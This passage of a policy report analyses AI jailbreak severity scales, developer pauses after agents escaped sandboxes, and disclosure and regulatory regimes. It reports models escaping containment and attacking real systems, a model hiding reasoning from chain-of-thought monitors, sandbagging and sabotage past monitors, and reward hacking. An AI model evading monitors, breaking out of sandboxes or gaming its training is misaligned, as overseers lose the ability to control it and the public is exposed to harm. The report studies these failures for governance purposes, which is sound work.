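But the baseline also rises when other developers protect their models badly. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release about the leaderboard described earlier, puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at roughly $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If raters count rivals' jailbroken models among the existing tools, one company's weak safeguards lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks in other companies' models.

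Suppose four companies release equally capable models in the same month, and someone jailbreaks all of them. Each company can truthfully say that the jailbreak of its model gives attackers no new abilities, because they could use any of the other three. All four jailbreaks would be rated CJS-0, although attackers could now do things that nobody outside the companies could do a month earlier. A fairer test would compare the jailbreaks with the tools available before any of these models came out.

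Raters could limit the problem by publishing the date and the list of tools with every score. They could also give a separate score for how dangerous the output is in absolute terms. A government needs the first score to decide whether to withdraw one model, and the second to judge whether hospitals and power companies should strengthen their defences.

Resilient Cyber criticises the scale for ignoring where the model is used. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. The article cites CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, which for years set the order in which US agencies made repairs. A federal directive has since replaced that approach with one that considers how attackers are actually using a flaw. CNAS's proposed severity test partly fills this gap with a depth axis, which separates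 jailbreaks that work in a single exchange from those that keep working while a model carries out a long task on its own.

### A second scale and later tests

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic helped to found, has since released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, says it is meant to provide a common method for measuring attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but reports finding no confirmation that Anthropic had shaped it.

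The Forum also uses four axes and a moving baseline, with scores from 0 to 3. It gives the top score for capability gain when a jailbroken model can attack about as well as the same model with no safeguards. That is easier to test than Anthropic's comparison with experts, because a developer can run both versions on the same tasks. The Forum stresses that a rating of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless. It invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework before then.

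Later tests of Fable 5 have been mostly favourable. In the leaderboard tests, 1,500 attacks on Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,200. GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well in these tests, but AI Frontiers reports that someone found a universal jailbreak for it that produced help with cyberattacks. Fable 5's result therefore gives only limited assurance.

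None of this shows how serious the Amazon bypass was, because FAR.AI was looking for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic has also moved on to newer versions, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests of Fable 5.2. Outside researchers could try Amazon's technique on harder code under the original conditions only if Anthropic brought back the classifier it replaced on 1 July.

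## Flaws in the safeguards that contain and monitor AI systems

Fable 5's classifiers guard against misuse by people, but other safeguards limit what a model does on its own during a task. These include sandboxes, which are isolated environments that contain the model, and monitors, often other AI models, which look for attempts to break out, steal data or get around a restriction.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their models had reached systems that these safeguards should have kept them out of. Withdrawing a product would have helped little, because the problems arose during training, testing or internal use. The companies had to decide which of those activities to stop and what evidence would justify resuming them.

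### Removing tools as a safe state

A language model by itself only produces text. It needs tools, such as the ability to run code or open web pages, to break out of a sandbox. A developer that doubts its sandbox can therefore take the tools away and keep using the model for work that needs only text.

Reactor licences work in a similar way. They divide operation into modes, from full power to cold shutdown, and specify the modes in which each safeguard has to be operable. If a safeguard fails, the plant may have to move to a mode that doesn't need it. For an AI model, the modes might be:

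- storage, in which nobody runs the model and its files need protection only against theft and tampering
- text only, in which people check the output before acting on it
- code without a network connection, which depends on the sandbox
- code with internet access, which also depends on network controls and on monitors that can stop the model in time

OpenAI restricted some of its work in July, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. The company restored more limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume.

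The comparison with reactors fails if the flawed safeguard also enforces the restricted mode. Reactor operators can confirm a shutdown with instruments that don't depend on the broken pump. But "no internet access" is usually a setting in the sandbox or the network, and that setting may be the flaw. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Removing the tools would have put the models in a safe state, but correcting the setting would have done so only after someone had tested it.

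In other respects an AI company can stop more easily than a reactor can. A half-trained model needs no cooling, and the company can save a copy and resume training later. It can also return to an earlier copy. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Claude Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it resumed from a copy that predated the behaviour. Stopping still has a safety drawback, because a developer that suspends cybersecurity tests for long will know less about how dangerous a new model is.

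### Four pauses compared

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause before the Hugging Face breach, involving a model that OpenAI had built to work alone for long periods. Earlier models had usually given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI paused again after the breach, and a third time in September, when a research model reached the internet through a configuration error. Anthropic paused some work after finding that Claude models had entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

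The table covers these four cases. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

| | OpenAI, long-horizon model | OpenAI, after the July breach | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, July and August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Gaps in the sandbox, and checks on single actions that missed the overall pattern | Weak isolation, and monitoring that did not cover every run with tools | A configuration error that opened a path to the internet | Outside test environments with one main layer of defence, their own configuration |
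| Stopped | Internal use of the model | Runs with code or internet tools, RL on models meant for release (two weeks), and the largest planned RL run (until 28 August) | RL training and internal use of the most capable models | External cyber tests of unreleased models, internal ones briefly, and higher-risk RL environments for several weeks |
| Continued | Retraining and testing of the model | Smaller training runs and tests under stricter controls | Attacks by OpenAI's own agents on the new defences | Lower-risk RL |
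| Substitute | A monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and on-call staff | Training with no live internet access | A classifier that blocks escape attempts, better isolation and rules for outside testers |
| Restart condition | A replay of past failures in which the monitor missed only minor ones | New security requirements for each type of work | Attack tests and repair of the flaws they exposed | New measures in place, with manual review of some environments |
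| Who checked | OpenAI | OpenAI, while METR reviewed the breach | OpenAI | Anthropic, with a METR investigation of the incidents to follow |

OpenAI said it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October after the September pause, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In November it still considered training frontier models responsible only without live internet access, and it was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI has not announced when these restrictions will end.

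By 31 August, Anthropic had only partly ended its pause. It had resumed external and internal cyber tests and most RL. Some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review, and others pending an updated classifier.

### How much to stop

OpenAI stopped more than Anthropic did. In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks but told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

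A narrow pause makes sense if the developer knows which activities are dangerous, and Anthropic had reason to doubt that it did. It had focused its monitoring on training and internal coding agents, and it acknowledged that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. In April it had frozen changes to its RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. Even after that overhaul, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automatic warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A pause limited to environments on a high-risk list depends on those same reviewers.

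OpenAI's pause was also limited, since the company kept running smaller experiments, partly to gather the evidence it wanted before restarting its largest run. This is reasonable, much as a plant might raise a reactor's power in steps, but a small run may not reveal what a more capable model would do. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment research into the new environments first, so the pause did not delay that research more than necessary.

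Before the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic had both switched off the safeguards that customers' models have, because a cybersecurity test has to measure what a model can do without them. That left containment as the main barrier. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents.

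Anthropic's new classifier partly solves this problem. It blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It doesn't block hacking itself, so testers can still measure how well a model attacks the intended target. If the classifier works, testers no longer have to choose between realism and a second layer of protection.

### Evidence for a restart

Before restoring access to its long-horizon model, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. One was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on its part of a cluster, but it timed out and had no effect. In another case, the model tried without a good reason to connect to other employees' machines. Someone who rated these actions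 by the harm they could have done, or by what they revealed about the model, might have judged them more serious.

The replay also used failures that OpenAI already knew about, so it was weak evidence of how the monitor would handle new ones. A stronger test would hide some failures from the people who build the monitor, as Anthropic did with its retrained jailbreak classifier. OpenAI reduced the risk by restoring only limited access and continuing to watch the model. It reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the first several weeks.

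Anthropic resumed its external tests before it fully understood why its models had attacked real systems. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed everything was a simulation. It later concluded that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements. The models had explained away considerable evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task.

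Restarting before the diagnosis was defensible, because a closed connection stops a model however recklessly it behaves. But the models' behaviour matters if containment fails again. In a replica of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act in about 80 percent of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught this behaviour. Its new offline monitors, which examine a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated.

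The flaw in Anthropic's monitoring had also lasted much longer than the pause. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic had begun its search only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In August it found an incident from January that its first search had missed, so the true delay was about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. The wider search provides good evidence about past incidents, but searching transcripts months later can't stop an attack.

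OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after the July breach, and the September incident came 23 days later. OpenAI had said in August that it designed its new controls so that one compromised component would not by itself open a path to the internet. In the September incident, a configuration error opened such a path for a research model. OpenAI says it contained the incident, which suggests that other layers worked, but its evidence that the controls would isolate its models had been too weak.

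For the October restart, OpenAI used a more demanding test in which teams of its own agents tried to escape from the restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, got out of sandboxes and reached the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs before training resumed. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that a monitor would notice.

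A search that finds several flaws is also evidence that others remain. Developers could estimate how many by having two teams search independently. In a hypothetical example, one team finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 of these are the same. A standard estimate of the total is then 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20. The teams have found 14 different flaws, so about 6 are probably left. The estimate will be too low if both teams use the same model, because they will tend to find and miss the same flaws. The company could still base a restart limit on it.

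Outside confirmation was limited. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had examined OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year and found several vulnerabilities, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the patches. Gina Neff, a technology researcher at Cambridge, had already called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release", as tbreak reported.

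### Releasing Astra with reasoning that is harder to monitor

In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra knowing that one of its safeguards had become weaker. Many monitors check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works, for signs of a harmful plan. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control this text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

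When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. It also sometimes got acts of sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes another finding from the launch documents, that just telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

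OpenAI relied on several other kinds of evidence and protection.

- In tests with tempting but forbidden targets, Sol went after them in 56 percent of cases without its production safeguards. Astra never did.
- In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.
- Monitors check Astra's actions as well as its reasoning whenever it uses tools, for customers as well as staff, and can stop it automatically.
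- OpenAI tightened the isolation around the model and required an alignment evaluation before internal use.

Most of this evidence concerns how often Astra misbehaves, and only the monitoring and isolation would help when it does. A low rate of misbehaviour, like the rarity of pipe breaks, should count when estimating interim risk but not when judging whether the safeguard works. Suppose Sol attempts something harmful 10 times in a million tasks and the monitor misses one attempt in 10, so that one gets through on average. If Astra makes only 5 attempts in as many tasks but the monitor misses 3 in 10, the average rises to 1.5. Halving the number of attempts makes up for a weaker monitor only if the miss rate at most doubles.

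The number of flags may also be misleading. If the monitor that raised them relied partly on the model's reasoning, Astra could receive half as many flags because its reasoning revealed less, even if it misbehaved just as often. The tests with forbidden targets are stronger evidence because they record what the model did, though they could still mislead if Astra recognised them as tests.

Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack. OpenAI's best reply is that the worst results came from tests in which people instructed Astra to evade its monitors, and that it found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. That makes the release easier to defend, but it isn't a plan to repair the safeguard. OpenAI said it would keep investigating the decline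 but set no deadline for reversing it, which was closer to accepting a weaker safeguard than to using a substitute with a deadline.

### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, while its training was still paused, OpenAI proposed a stricter default in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

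The misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues concerned a model already in use, whereas OpenAI's proposal applies during training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had earlier suggested that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to train or otherwise develop, as well as to deploy.

For a run in which the model executes code, a simple safety case might make three claims, each with its own evidence.

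1. The model cannot reach the internet. The evidence would be attack tests by the strongest models available.
2. If it does reach the internet, a monitor will notice. The developer could test this by staging escapes.
3. The run will stop before the model does serious harm. Timed drills would show how long stopping takes.

A safety case like this shows which claims a newly discovered flaw affects. The September incident would have undermined the claim about internet access, and the run's safety would then have depended on the monitor and how quickly the run could be stopped. Under the proposed rule, the developer would have to repair the argument before continuing, so the burden of proof would fall on whoever wants to train.

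OpenAI's August rules show why the timing needs its own evidence. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging a concern. If a critical boundary had likely been breached, staff had another 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false, or they had to pause the work. This default favours stopping, but the process could take about an hour, which is about the time the long-horizon model had needed to find a way out of its sandbox. By November, OpenAI had made the stop automatic if a model reached the internet. It could also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

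A safety case for training is harder to keep valid than one for a finished product, because the model becomes more capable during the run. A sandbox that contains the model in the first week may not contain it in the sixth. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by recommending attack tests with copies saved during the run, subject to a safety analysis. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists other recommendations, including tamper-proof records of what agents do and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. The guidelines cover only RL training, so they would not have applied to the internal use in which the long-horizon model's failures were discovered.

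Two months later OpenAI proposed that all leading developers adopt shared capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each one. The first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The weakness OpenAI had accepted in Astra could then become a reason not to build a more capable model. OpenAI suggested locating the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and other tests. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity values, because OpenAI calculated them with internal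 code.

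## Who rates a flaw in an AI safeguard and who can order a stop

OpenAI and Anthropic each judged how serious their own containment failures were and when to restart. A reactor's owner is also the first to judge its own equipment, but NRC inspectors work at the plant, where they can read the records and challenge the decision. No law in the United States or the European Union requires an AI developer to accept a resident inspector.

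A developer has strong reasons to call a flaw minor, because a high rating may drive away customers or help someone sue it. But it also knows the most about the flaw. It can run the model with and without safeguards, search its logs for anyone who exploited the flaw, and change the classifier within hours. An impartial outsider without that access may misjudge the flaw. Independent review therefore helps only if the reviewer has enough access to check the rating and someone has the power to act on it.

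### Reporting a jailbreak from outside

Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argued in AI Frontiers in August 2026 that people who find jailbreaks often have nowhere safe to report them. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to do so. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws.

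SpaceXAI's bounty programme directs reports about its models to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and attached redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. Someone may have fixed the flaw, but he had no way to find out.

Researchers who look for jailbreaks without an invitation also take a legal risk. Asking for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and the legal protections for people who test ordinary software may not cover jailbreak research.

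Both authors have a stake in the subject. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments and might get work from a new body that needed outside testers. FAR.AI also publishes its own minimum standard for safeguards, released with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks himself and could gain from better rewards and public credit. These interests are a reason for caution about their proposals, but anyone can check which reporting channels a developer offers.

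### Reasons for confidentiality

The main reason to keep a jailbreak confidential is that attackers can use a published one until the developer fixes it. Its answers can also be dangerous in themselves, and nobody can recall a weapon recipe once it is public.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that confidentiality reduces this risk but argue that the agreements go too far. Anthropic's bounty terms forbid researchers to disclose even fixed jailbreaks without the company's express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. It is also unclear whether a researcher may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

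It is easy to justify keeping a flaw secret until it is repaired, but much harder afterward. A general description of how serious the flaw was and how long it lasted would help attackers little and would let customers judge how quickly the developer responds.

Anthropic already has looser rules for cybersecurity. After the suspension of Fable 5, it opened an unpaid channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the report at a time agreed with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. Another possible reason is that defenders can patch the software flaws a cyber jailbreak reveals, but have no comparable remedy for a published biological recipe. That would justify keeping the model's biological answers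 secret, but not concealing that someone found a jailbreak.

Google gives a different reason for having no disclosure programme for jailbreaks. It has said fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's retraining experiment, described earlier, supports their claim for simple attacks, although Anthropic also expected some attacks to need months of work.

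Even if every repair were slow, Google would still benefit from hearing about the flaw early. Its product tools are a poor way to report it. When tested, they let a user mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but not describe the method that had produced it.

### Developers as graders

Developers usually rate reported jailbreaks with criteria that researchers can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that one developer may give its highest severity rating to a flaw that another would hardly notice. Gleave's organisation has contacts at many developers, but he reports that they dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

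Fear of lawsuits may make this worse. The article cites legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence, so a developer might prefer not to acknowledge a report at all. There is no direct evidence that this is why reports go unanswered, and understaffed safety teams would also leave reports unanswered.

The new severity scales should make ratings easier to compare, but developers wrote those too. Anthropic drafted one with its Glasswing partners. The other comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. With a common scale, a developer can still choose the lower score whenever a case is close.

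Independent regrading could detect this. Suppose outside experts regrade 40 reports, disagree with the developer on 12, and give a higher rating in all 12. If the developer's errors were equally likely in either direction, that result would have a one in 4,096 chance. It would be good evidence of bias even if the developer could defend each rating on its own. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar system in which a researcher could appeal to an independent expert and the developer would publish how often it overruled these experts.

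The developers' broader safety frameworks have a similar weakness. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. Without clear authority, staff who agree that a flaw is serious may still not know who can take the model offline.

### Outside tests

Some organisations already test safeguards without the developer's permission. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) secretly tried to get Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to help plan attacks, using two for a plot involving explosives and the other two for an attack on the electrical grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that safeguards on all four responded, for instance by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but that the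 investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing.

GAO concluded that the resulting plans were largely viable, though the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details in the plans had come from. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the four platforms. The tests show that the safeguards can fail, but not how often they do or how much the answers added to what an attacker could find elsewhere.

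The test results were also slow to reach the public. GAO finished its report on 16 October and released it on 18 November, at least five months after the tests. By then, a developer might have replaced the model or the classifier. GAO cannot require a developer to repair anything.

Private trackers publish faster. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes results dated 18 November for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7 percent chance of breaking through Gemini's safeguards, compared with 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

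Gray Swan says it funds its public tests independently and controls the findings, according to iAfrica. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models the tracker rates. An Nvidia model had the worst result on one test, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. But a rating that could take a product off the market would need stricter rules on such relationships.

### Two proposals for an independent judge

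Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to accept reports all year. It would check who the researchers are, grade their jailbreaks on a public scale, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited period to make repairs before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would also publish how long each developer took.

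Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. Its normal policy is to publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, even without a patch. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process, but developers don't have to take part.

A fixed publication date may suit jailbreaks less well. Suppose one jailbreak works on four developers' models. Three developers fix it within a week, and the fourth needs 60 days. If the clearinghouse publishes after 45 days, attackers have 15 days to use the jailbreak on the fourth model. If it waits, the fourth developer has little reason to hurry. The clearinghouse could publish that developer's name and the severity on day 45 but withhold the method.

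The clearinghouse would have a conflict of interest, because developers would pay for the bounties and it might hesitate to offend them. Its collection of unrepaired jailbreaks would be a valuable target for thieves. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement for its members to share such information. The agreement avoids a new central body but leaves developers in control. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for public figures on how much members use it.

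CNAS proposed a government process in June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, and the National Security Agency would meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. They would collect jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and try the attack on other companies' models. They would also rate four things.

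- Universality, or how many kinds of request the jailbreak works for.
- Depth, or how long a task the jailbreak keeps working for.
- Unlocks, meaning how dangerous the resulting content or behaviour is and whether people could already get it elsewhere.
- Diffusion, or how many people have the jailbreak or could reproduce it.

The government would then match its response to the risk. Besides restricting the model, it could help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would make sense if the jailbreak had already spread.

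In the Fable 5 case, this process could have produced the missing test on harder code within days. The dispute was over what the jailbreak unlocked, and a scale alone would not have settled that.

CNAS does not say what rating should lead to a withdrawal or how long an assessment may take, so a developer still couldn't predict the outcome. The government isn't a neutral judge, since CAISI's parent department ordered the June restrictions. An independent clearinghouse could rate the flaw and leave the response to the government. Officials would then find it harder to adjust the rating to justify a decision they had already made.

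### Legal duties and powers

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to stop a flawed model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include the models behind the main chatbots. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 93 allows it to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

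The Commission may not hear about the flaw in time to use this power. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay, but the act defines these as incidents that have already caused harm, such as a death, serious property damage or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. A jailbreak that nobody has misused yet doesn't qualify. The act's scientific panel, which includes Gleave, can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. Models released before August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027.

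The EU's voluntary Code of Practice covers more of this gap. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the Commission a report on each model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update the report within a reasonable time if they have grounds to believe that this reasoning has been materially undermined. A universal jailbreak could well undermine it to that degree. If they find the risk unacceptable, they must reduce it before proceeding, if necessary by restricting or withdrawing the model. But the developer itself decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code's fixed deadlines, from two to 15 days for a first report, apply only to serious incidents.

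California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm. An exception is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour. A sandbox escape might therefore count, but an ordinary jailbreak would not.

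Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promised in its framework to restrict a model within a week of a serious jailbreak, the state could enforce that promise, but it would have little to enforce if the developer had promised only to investigate.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. An earlier version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed the ban.

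Federal policy is mostly voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. *Gold Eagle* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the clearinghouse, launched in July, as a system to collect and rank these flaws and coordinate repairs. If an AI model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the clearinghouse can help get it patched. The order does not provide for reports of jailbreaks that would let criminals use the same model to find such flaws.

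The order also states that its section on releasing advanced models does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 under export-control law. The disclaimer covered only that section, so it did not protect developers from other federal powers.

| Rule | Report of a flaw that has caused no harm | Repair deadline | Power to stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
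| EU AI Act | Not required | None | European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | An updated model report, if the flaw undermines the reasons for accepting the risk | None | The developer decides |
| California SB 53 | Required only in some cases of deception by a model | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same as in California | None | None |
| June 2026 executive order | Not required | None | None |
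| US export controls | Not required | None | Commerce Department |

Suppose a developer's staff find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, see no sign that anyone has used it, and expect the fix to take three weeks. Under the Code of Practice, the developer would probably have to update its report to the Commission. It would not have to tell California or the federal government, and no law would set a deadline for fixing the flaw or withdrawing the model. By contrast, a reactor operator whose emergency pump was inoperable would have a fixed time to repair it or shut down the reactor.

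### A federal reporting duty under discussion

The federal government is considering stricter rules. In October President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* cites the task force's statement that reporting and correcting security incidents is a national security duty, not a voluntary step. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes a warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But UA.News found no mention of how the government would check compliance or punish violations.

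Clayton said the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Nobody processed the applications, and the department's systems were not compromised. Most state rules would require reporting only for much more serious harm, so Clayton appears to want a much broader duty.

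The task force's charter reportedly includes the question of whether developers should have to notify the government of attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its recommendations are due in February 2027. A duty to report every attempt would be unworkable, because automated tools can make hundreds of attempts in a few hours and most fail against a well-protected model. A more useful rule would cover successful bypasses above a certain severity, but officials would need an agreed severity scale and someone to check the developer's rating.

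*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants. Federal agencies would also define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards required at each level. Examiners could see logs and test results that outside researchers lack, and could review a flaw before the developer settles on its own rating.

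Access alone may not be enough, since the resident inspector at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant saw signs of the corrosion but did not recognise them. An examiner at an AI company would need both the training to interpret a jailbreak report and a direct line to an official who could order a stop.
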